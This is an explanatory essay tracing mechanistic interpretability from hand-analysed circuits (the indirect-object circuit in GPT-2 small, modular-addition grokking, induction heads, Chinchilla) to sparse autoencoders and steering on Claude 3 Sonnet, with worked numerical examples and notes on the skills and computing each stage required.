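# How interpretability work moved from hand-analysed circuits to large-scale dictionary learning, and what skills it came to require

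## Circuits, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does. Nobody specifies what each weight is for, so researchers try to work this out afterwards. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared the task to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

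Until about 2022, the field's best-known results came from a few people who traced computations by hand, mostly in small models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders on the internals of a one-layer language model. By mid-2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had done the same with production models, and the work began to need large computing clusters and people who could run them. Researchers changed their methods because of how language models seem to store information.

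### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. If the input is "The cat sat on the", software first splits it into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a good model gives "mat" a fairly high one.

The model starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token. In small models the list has a few hundred entries, in large ones it can have tens of thousands. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). A layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it, so the old contents stay in place unless a later layer cancels them. This running list is the residual stream. If h stands for the residual stream before a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer does two things:

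h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the attention part of the layer, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the other part. Since every step is an addition, the final list equals the starting list plus the contributions of all the attention and MLP parts. A researcher can therefore examine each part's contribution separately.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's list to another's. In the example, the list for the last token, "the", starts with information about that word and nothing about cats. Only attention heads can add information from "cat" or "sat". Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work can be split into two separate calculations, one for how much weight to give each earlier token and one for what to copy from those tokens.

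The MLP works on each token's list separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. In the original transformer that function was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. An activation is the list of numbers at one internal point for one token, such as the residual stream after layer 10 or the neuron outputs in that layer.

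### Circuits, and the neurons that blocked them

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) introduced the idea with InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curved edges at different angles. The team looked at the weights feeding these neurons and found strong positive connections from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the shape of the curve. They tested this interpretation in seven ways. For example, they drew artificial curves, and rotated real images to see whether one neuron stopped responding as the next one started. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original.

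This is strong evidence, and gathering it took mainly time, which a larger computer would not have reduced much. Olah and colleagues wrote of spending thousands of hours on individual neurons.

In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to attention heads in language models. In two-layer models, they found pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Barack Obama" has occurred once and "Barack" comes up again, one head has already marked "Obama" as the token that followed "Barack", and a second head uses the mark to find "Obama" and raise its probability. These models had no MLP layers, however. The team had much less success in understanding MLP layers and called this a major weakness of the work.

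Most neurons in MLPs have no single meaning. *Zoom In* had already described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and checked that it was not responding to some visual property common to all three. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits very hard to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each combines 25 possible connections.

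The problem is worse in language models. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. A better explainer might have done better, so the figure may undercount the neurons that have a clear meaning. Still, if so few neurons could be described, researchers could not trace circuits through a large model neuron by neuron.

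### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out an explanation that several people had already suggested for why training would produce such neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts. Each concept, or feature, then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and the directions overlap a little.

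In their simplest experiment, they trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was active only rarely, the network represented more than two.

If the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon and one feature is active at strength 1, the activation measures 1 along that feature's direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each value and applying ReLU leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are active, each measures only 0.19 and is removed by the same step, while the inactive feature between them measures 0.62 and survives. The network would miss both concepts that are present and register one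 that is absent. The scheme therefore works well only when features seldom occur together, which is plausible for language because any given sentence touches on very few of the things a model knows about. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of sparse features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, though it leaves open what trained models do.

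If superposition is right, the units worth studying are directions. Standard methods for simplifying data, such as principal component analysis, cannot find them, because they never return more directions than the activation has entries. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this as a main reason why the field turned to dictionary learning, which finds a large set of directions such that each activation is the sum of a few of them. Elhage and colleagues had listed dictionary learning in 2022 as one of the ways to deal with superposition, but warned that for a truly large model it would mean factorising a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, an engineering problem unlike the ones AI companies were used to. The superposition hypothesis was still in dispute in 2026. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI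 from the Inside*, called it unestablished for large language models, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) listed as an open question whether it describes trained models or is merely useful.

### The sparse autoencoder

Older dictionary-learning methods run a separate search for every data point, which is far too slow for billions of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network that guesses the answer in one step. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a longer list f, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from f:

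f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small. The notation is that of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, who trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models:

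L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The right-hand term is a chosen number λ times the sum of the entries of f, and it pushes the SAE towards using few features.

This example uses an activation of three numbers, x = (0.6, 0.8, 1), and a dictionary of five features. The weights below are picked by hand to keep the arithmetic simple, and b_dec is zero.

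| Feature | Column of W_dec | Row of W_enc | b_enc | Before ReLU | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Kitchens | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2. Music | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3. A noun comes next | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Household pets | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | −2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. The sentence is over | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

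For feature 4, the encoder computes 2.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.8 − 2.5 = 1. The decoder then adds the columns of features 3 and 4 and gets (0.6, 0.8, 1), which is exactly x. At the last token of "The cat sat on the", a sensible description of x would be a pet and an upcoming noun.

Adding 0.6 of kitchens, 0.8 of music and 1 of "a noun comes next" also rebuilds the same x without error, so reconstruction alone cannot rule this answer out. The sparsity term can rule it out because, with λ = 0.1, its loss is 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the pets answer.

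If λ is too large, the loss is lowest when the SAE represents nothing. At λ = 2, the pets answer has a loss of 4, while switching every feature off gives a loss of only 2. Even at λ = 0.1, the penalty makes every active feature come out slightly too weak, because lowering both from 1 to 0.95 reduces the loss from 0.200 to 0.195. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage and describe several later designs that avoid it, some by directly limiting the number of active features. Designers also usually fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by halving the entries of f and doubling the columns.

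Training produces only directions. Researchers add the labels in the table afterwards, by reading the passages on which a feature is most active or by having another model read them. A label can be wrong even when the loss is low.

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how the model computes what comes next. A transcoder partly describes that computation. It has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it takes the input of a layer, usually an MLP, and is trained to predict the layer's output rather than reconstruct its input. In the toy example, the column for household pets would hold whatever the MLP adds to the residual stream when a pet comes up. Because a transcoder approximates the MLP's output, researchers can substitute it for the MLP and trace how features influence one another through it. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which show which features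 influenced which on a single prompt, use a method closely related to the transcoder.

### Five kinds of skill

This work draws on five kinds of skill, and how much of each was needed varied between the projects of 2022 to 2026.

Mathematical reasoning about a model means rewriting its computation in an equivalent form that is easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues multiplied together weight matrices that efficient programs keep separate, so that they could analyse what an attention head copies independently of where it copies from. This required linear algebra and could be done on paper.

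Experimental judgement is the ability to choose a test that could prove an explanation wrong, and to know how far to trust a measurement. One such test is the hand-set curve detector. Another is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation from one run of a model with that from another run to see what that part of the model contributes. Evaluating SAEs also takes judgement. He et al. measured how much of the variation in the activations their SAEs captured, and how much worse the language model predicted text when the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones. Allowing more active features barely changed the captured variation but generally improved the model's predictions, so a researcher who looked only at captured variation would have missed the improvement.

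Training a network takes skill in choosing the learning rate, the starting weights and λ, and in noticing when a run has gone wrong. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 per cent of the features in a poorly tuned SAE can be dead, meaning that they almost never become active.

Data and distributed-systems engineering begins with activation harvesting, which means running text through a model and saving its activations as training data. It also includes sharding, which splits a model or dataset across several processors or machines. The workload grows quickly because each layer studied needs its own SAE and, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, the SAE typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. A study by He and colleagues used 14 data-centre GPUs for models of at most 8 billion parameters, and it covered only some layers of the largest.

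Tool building covers the software that saves and alters activations inside a running model, and the interfaces people use to search a dictionary of thousands or millions of features. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing released SAEs, is an example. Such work was needed before dictionary learning. The byline of the 2021 paper on two-layer models already marks core research and core infrastructure contributors separately, and Nelson Elhage is listed as both.

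## Analysing a circuit by hand in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one of the best-known hand-analysed circuits, which GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It had learned from ordinary web pages, whereas most earlier circuits in language models came from tiny networks that researchers had trained for study. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the result perhaps the third example of a well-understood circuit in a real model.

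### The task and its score

The input is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so the team called the task indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The team built its test sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Every name is a single token, which keeps the words aligned across sentences.

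A language model's raw output is a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If Mary's logit exceeds John's by d, the model gives Mary e^d times John's probability. In one example from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial that retraces the study, GPT-2 small's logits are 18.09 for Mary and 15.35 for John. The difference is 2.74, and e^2.74 is about 15, which matches the probabilities of 70 per cent for Mary and 4.5 per cent for John.

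This logit difference was the study's main measure. It does not measure whether the model expects a name at all, rather than "the" or "them". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of them.

*GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) tested the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one of the study's two name orders and found that it fails for some names, such as Lisa, which the average does not show. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent. That lower figure probably reflects a stricter score, since the model can rank a word like "the" above both names.

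### Patching, one step at a time

To find the heads that matter, Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with a version that has three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats in this version, so there is no single right answer. If replacing a head's output on the original sentence with its output on this version harms the model's performance, the head was carrying something the task needs.

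Ordinary activation patching replaces the head's output and lets everything after it change. This measures the head's total effect, but it does not separate what the head adds to the output directly from what it does by influencing later heads. The team therefore devised path patching, which isolates one route:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again with one head's output taken from the three-name sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, so that none can react.
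3. Save the result at the end of the route, for example the final state of the residual stream.
4. Run the original sentence once more with that saved result in place, and measure the logit difference.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the output, and three of them raised the logit of the correct name. These three gave the indirect object an average of 59 per cent of their attention from the last token. To check whether they copy names in general, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The team called them name mover heads, then used path patching again to find what steered their attention, working backwards through the model.

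This led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which the team called S-inhibition heads because they turn attention away from the subject, John. A patching experiment showed what information they pass on. Take the original sentence and a copy with the first two names swapped:

- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
- When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to

In both sentences, the answer is Mary and the repeated name is John. Only the position of the first "John" differs. The team took the four heads' outputs from the swapped sentence, inserted them into the run on the original, and recomputed the rest of the model. On average, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave John roughly 2.7 times Mary's probability.

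If the heads had passed on only the name "John", the swap would have changed nothing, so they must also carry the position of the repeated name. In the swapped sentence, the repeated name is the first one. The original sentence has Mary in that position, so the name movers avoided Mary. The name matters less than the position. When the team took the outputs from a sentence with random names but kept the repeated name in the same position as in the original, the difference fell only to 2.45.

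The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the one after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by using the previous token heads |
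| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring this information to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The backup heads surprised the team. When it removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. The team kept the eight replacements whose effect exceeded 2 per cent, a cut-off it called arbitrary. The size of the circuit therefore depends partly on the team's choices, and a version of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the NeurIPS conference website reports 28 heads.

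### Three tests of the explanation

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole by knocking out heads, which meant replacing a head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. The average keeps information about grammar but removes information about which name repeats.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does the task alone. With every head outside the circuit knocked out, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87 per cent of it. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so a good faithfulness score cannot show that the list of heads is complete.

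Completeness asks whether circuit and model still match after the same damage to both. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the model and K any set of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The 13-head circuit failed when K was the set of name movers, because removing them left no heads in the circuit to raise Mary's logit, while the full model still had its backup heads. The 26-head circuit passed when K was a whole class of heads or a random set. But when the team built K one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap between the circuit and the model, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. The team could not explain these sets, which mixed heads from several classes. The large gap meant that the 26-head circuit still lacked something the model uses.

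A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed in at least one situation. Removing head 7.9 when the other three S-inhibition heads are already removed lowers the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Removing backup head 9.0 after the other name movers and the negative heads have been removed lowers it only from 0.45 to 0.41. All 26 heads passed, but removing a head only had to change the logit difference by 1 per cent of the model's original score.

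If the model works by dropping repeated names, it should struggle when both names repeat. The team tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With John in the inserted sentence instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The team acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their account of the main mechanism. The study left the MLPs unexplained, although the model fails the task when all of them after the first layer are knocked out.

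### What the work took

All five authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and one was also at the University of California, Berkeley. They did not have to train a model. GPT-2 small's parameters take up about half a gigabyte, so it runs on a single ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

Their code used Easy-Transformer, a forerunner of TransformerLens. TransformerLens is a free library that lets researchers save or change any activation in a model with a few lines of code. Its tutorial is a notebook, a document that mixes text, code and results, and it runs in a web browser on a GPU rented or borrowed from Google. One command loads the model, and another runs eight test sentences and saves every activation. The library is designed mainly to keep the time between an idea and a result as short as possible. A newcomer needed some Python and linear algebra, but no experience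 of running a cluster.

The harder part was learning to reason about what a transformer could plausibly do. At the last token of the example, an attention head cannot easily tell one "John" from two, because giving 0.3 of its attention to each of two copies has the same result as giving 0.6 to one. The repetition is much easier to detect at the second "John", where the model only has to check whether the same token came before. After that, an MLP might delete "John" from the residual stream, or a head might avoid attending to "John". A researcher can tell these apart by checking which components directly raise the logit for "Mary". If they are mostly heads that attend to "Mary", the second explanation is more likely, and it turned out to be right.

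Small choices in the set-up could also mislead. GPT-2 small has a built-in bias of about one logit towards "John" over "Mary", so the tutorial runs every sentence with the names in both roles. In knockouts, replacing a component's output with its average over ordinary test sentences would have preserved the information that some name repeats, which is part of what the circuit has to detect.

### Addition on a circle

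In January 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues published *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which relied more on mathematics. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). The network soon memorised the 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

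The trained network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. If α and β are the angles of the two numbers, the attention and MLP parts add them with identities from school trigonometry, such as:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For every possible answer c, the final weights compute cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. The network adds up the results at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would leave near-ties. For 55 + 71, k = 14 gives the right answer, 13, a score of 1, but it also gives 21 a score of 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores about 1.4.

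The team found this by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the network's weights. Almost all of the weight was on five frequencies. Removing those five reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. Once the team knew the mechanism, they could also track it during training, and they found that it had formed gradually before the sudden jump in accuracy. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still considered grokking the most complete demonstration of this kind of measurement.

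Three of the five authors were independent researchers. Training such a network takes little computing power, but understanding it required someone to recognise trigonometry in a table of weights. The evidence is stronger than for GPT-2 small, partly because the network does only one thing and the team could test it on every possible input.

### Induction heads in Anthropic's own models

Both studies fit the view that a few people could do leading work on small models in this period, but an Anthropic study from March 2022, eight months before the GPT-2 one, does not. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) returned to the heads that continue repeated patterns such as "Barack Obama". They asked whether these heads explain most of in-context learning, which here means that a model predicts later words in a text better than earlier ones.

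"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 models at many points during training. Most had between one and six layers, but six came from a series that Anthropic also used for other projects. These ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest being over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early in training, during the same period that in-context learning sharply improved.

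The team tested for a causal link in the small models by removing heads one at a time. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. The team did not run these removals on the six larger models, so the evidence there is only correlational. Larger models have more heads to remove, and each test takes more compute. The total compute grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model 1,000 times larger needs about 10,000 times as much. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported such a test on an artificial prediction task. Without induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance.

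Much of the 2022 study depended on people who were not doing interpretability. Most of Anthropic's technical staff had contributed to the software for training models across many processors, and others kept the cluster running and helped with the team's unusual jobs. Nelson Elhage built Garcon, the internal tool used to collect the data. Outsiders could check some of the results. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in public models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, using computing time from the research group EleutherAI. But he was examining finished models, and only a company training a 13-billion-parameter model could follow one through training.

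### Seventy billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same methods on Chinchilla, the company's 70-billion-parameter language model. They studied how it produces the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer. They needed a large model because the 7-billion-parameter version scored only 26 per cent when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while Chinchilla scored 68 per cent.

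Chinchilla has 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64), compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. The first part of the analysis still worked. The team calculated how much each head and MLP added directly to the correct letter's logit, and found that 45 of them accounted for 80 per cent of the positive contributions. Patching in all 45 from another question recovered most of the model's performance on that question. Some of the heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copied it.

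The team had more trouble explaining how these heads recognise the correct letter. A head compares lists of 128 numbers to decide where to attend, and the team could reduce each list to three numbers without harming performance on ordinary questions. They suspected that the three numbers stand for "first item in a list", "second item" and so on. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. Their explanation was therefore only partly right, and they could not explain the rest of the mechanism or most of the circuit that feeds these heads.

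The project took more engineering than the work on GPT-2 small. The code was first written for small models, and János Kramár redesigned it extensively to run on large ones. Colleagues who worked on DeepMind's language models helped the team connect to those models and accepted changes to make the research possible. Lieberum and colleagues still found human labour to be a main obstacle and called for more automation.

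### Automating the search

Three months earlier, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) had published an attempt at automation, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They observed that most circuit studies followed the same steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with example sentences and a score, and decide which parts of the model to treat as units. They then run patching experiments until they have removed everything unnecessary. Their program, ACDC, automates the patching.

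ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards through the connections between heads and MLPs. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from an altered sentence. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. One test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Of about 32,000 connections, ACDC kept 68, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

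On the names task, ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers, because they lower the score it is designed to preserve. Its results also varied greatly with the threshold, the score and the altered sentences. People still had to choose these and work out what each surviving head does. ACDC mainly automated the long series of patching runs.

It did not make a model like Chinchilla easy to study either. Chinchilla has about 33 times as many heads and MLPs as GPT-2 small, so it has roughly 1,000 times as many possible connections, and each test means running a model 600 times larger.

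Researchers checked programs like this against the circuits that people had found by hand, although even Conmy and colleagues doubted that those circuits were fully correct. The circuits have since become less useful for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that appears to rediscover one may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main heads of the names circuit from the published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

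ACDC could divide a model into single neurons, but this would add many more connections, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, many of the neurons would have no single meaning. The Chinchilla team had treated each MLP layer as one unit and pointed out that this hides what its neurons do. Researchers later returned to tracing circuits by hand, with dictionary features and eventually neurons as the parts, but they first needed dictionaries for large models.

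## Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and the handling of activation data

Anthropic's first detailed test of dictionary learning, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), used a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. The researchers called it in some sense the simplest language model they did not understand. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model. The sparse autoencoder itself changed little, and most of the new difficulties came from the size of the dictionaries and the amount of data needed to train them.

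### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Before settling on sparse autoencoders, the team tried to train models whose neurons would have one meaning each. Brian Chen produced models in which neurons typically fired one at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. The team explained this with a calculation. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron comes on only in A, the model predicts the right word in A but can only split its prediction evenly among three words in the other contexts. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron comes on in both A and B, the model splits its prediction between two words in every context, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

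The team also tried several older dictionary-learning methods. These were slow, and the team worried that they might be too powerful and find features that the model itself cannot access.

To collect training data, the team ran 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, through the model and kept the activations for 250 tokens of each, or 10 billion in total. Training used just over 8 billion of them, each only once. More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret, although the team judged this by eye.

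The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 most closely. One of the model's neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The features were much more specific, and included one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Some were narrower than the team had expected, including hundreds for the word "the", such as one for "the" in physics texts and one for "the" in mathematics texts.

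Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single metric of dictionary quality but did not find a satisfactory one. They relied partly on Adam Jermyn, who graded a random set of features by hand on a 14-point scale.

A one-layer model was small enough for one researcher outside Anthropic to check the work. Neel Nanda repeated the main result before the paper came out. He trained a sparse autoencoder on a public one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. Over half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and he could not explain why they shared it. He released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and what he called very rough training code.

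Bricken and colleagues did not expect this to last. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large, the encoder and decoder would together need 20 billion weights. Many features would also be rare, so training the dictionary might require much of the text used to train the language model, and could cost more than training the model itself. They wrote that a large part of mechanistic interpretability would now depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", and they were hopeful because AI companies were good at solving such problems.

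### A better recipe

The 2023 training method worked badly for large dictionaries, which often ended up with many dead or nearly identical features. The team described a new one in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes published in April. It considered a change to the sparsity penalty the most important improvement. Instead of fixing the length of every decoder column at 1, the new method lets columns have any length but includes the length in the penalty:

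L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

Here f_i is the activation of feature i and d_i its decoder column. Halving one and doubling the other leaves the penalty unchanged.

The team generally adopted a change if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1 per cent, or if it simplified the method and left the loss about the same. With the new recipe, fewer than 1 per cent of features were dead at the end of training, and the team could train dictionaries of several million features without trouble.

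It also worked out how to spend a fixed amount of computing. The cost of training a sparse autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so a team can afford twice as many features if it halves the steps. To find the best balance, the team trained many small autoencoders with different combinations and recorded which gave the lowest loss at each cost. The best number of features and the best number of steps both followed power laws, meaning that each grows as the computing budget C raised to a fixed exponent:

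features ∝ C^p, steps ∝ C^q

Because the number of features times the number of steps has to equal the budget, the exponents p and q must add up to 1. If p were 0.6 and q were 0.4, for example, ten times the computing would allow four times as many features and 2.5 times as many steps. On Sonnet, too, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Templeton and colleagues used the results to choose the number of steps for their largest dictionary and to narrow down the learning rates to try. They left the units off some of their plots and did not give Sonnet's size, for commercial and safety reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing the project used.

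### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training on it took less compute. Because every earlier layer adds to it, it might also reveal features that several layers produce together.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Features in use | Features for San Francisco |
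|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the dictionaries captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

The team counted a feature as dead if it did not fire on any of 10 million sampled tokens. By that measure, two-thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were dead. The 4M dictionary had 35 per cent dead features, although the same recipe had left under 1 per cent dead in earlier experiments, so experience with small models was an unreliable guide. Some of these features may only have been rare, because a feature that fires once in 50 million tokens would probably not fire in a sample of that size.

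### Testing what the features mean

A feature's label should describe the texts that activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues tested this on four features with simple interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well about 1,000 examples for each feature fitted its label. The examples with the strongest activations fitted very well, but the fit was worse at weaker activations. For example, the bridge feature also responded weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

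*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by an outside reader, welcomes the result but objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. Labels based on a feature's strongest examples can therefore make it seem more specific than it is.

Templeton and colleagues replied in advance, in effect, that strong activations have the most influence on what the model does.

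The team found it harder to measure the converse, whether a feature fires every time its concept comes up, and made only a basic check. They gave Sonnet the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active feature each time. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

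Craig Citro looked more closely at a feature that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The feature also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It fired on attempts to divide by zero but not on typos in English prose, which suggested that it wasn't simply detecting spelling mistakes. The team concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

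To compare features with neurons, the team had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use the explanations to predict when each would be active. The predictions were significantly better for the features. Most of the features tested also had no close match among individual neurons, as for 82 per cent of them, no neuron in earlier layers had activity that correlated with the feature's above 0.3.

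### Steering

None of this establishes that Sonnet uses the features. To test that, the team fixed a feature at a chosen strength and watched what the model wrote, a technique called steering. If f_i is the feature's normal activation, d_i its direction and c the chosen strength, the new activation is:

x′ = x + (c − f_i) d_i

The part of x that the autoencoder fails to rebuild stays unchanged. In the toy dictionary for "The cat sat on the", the household pets feature has a strength of 1 and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Setting its strength to 10 changes the activation from (0.6, 0.8, 1) to (6, 8, 1). The team made this change at every token and ran the remaining layers as usual.

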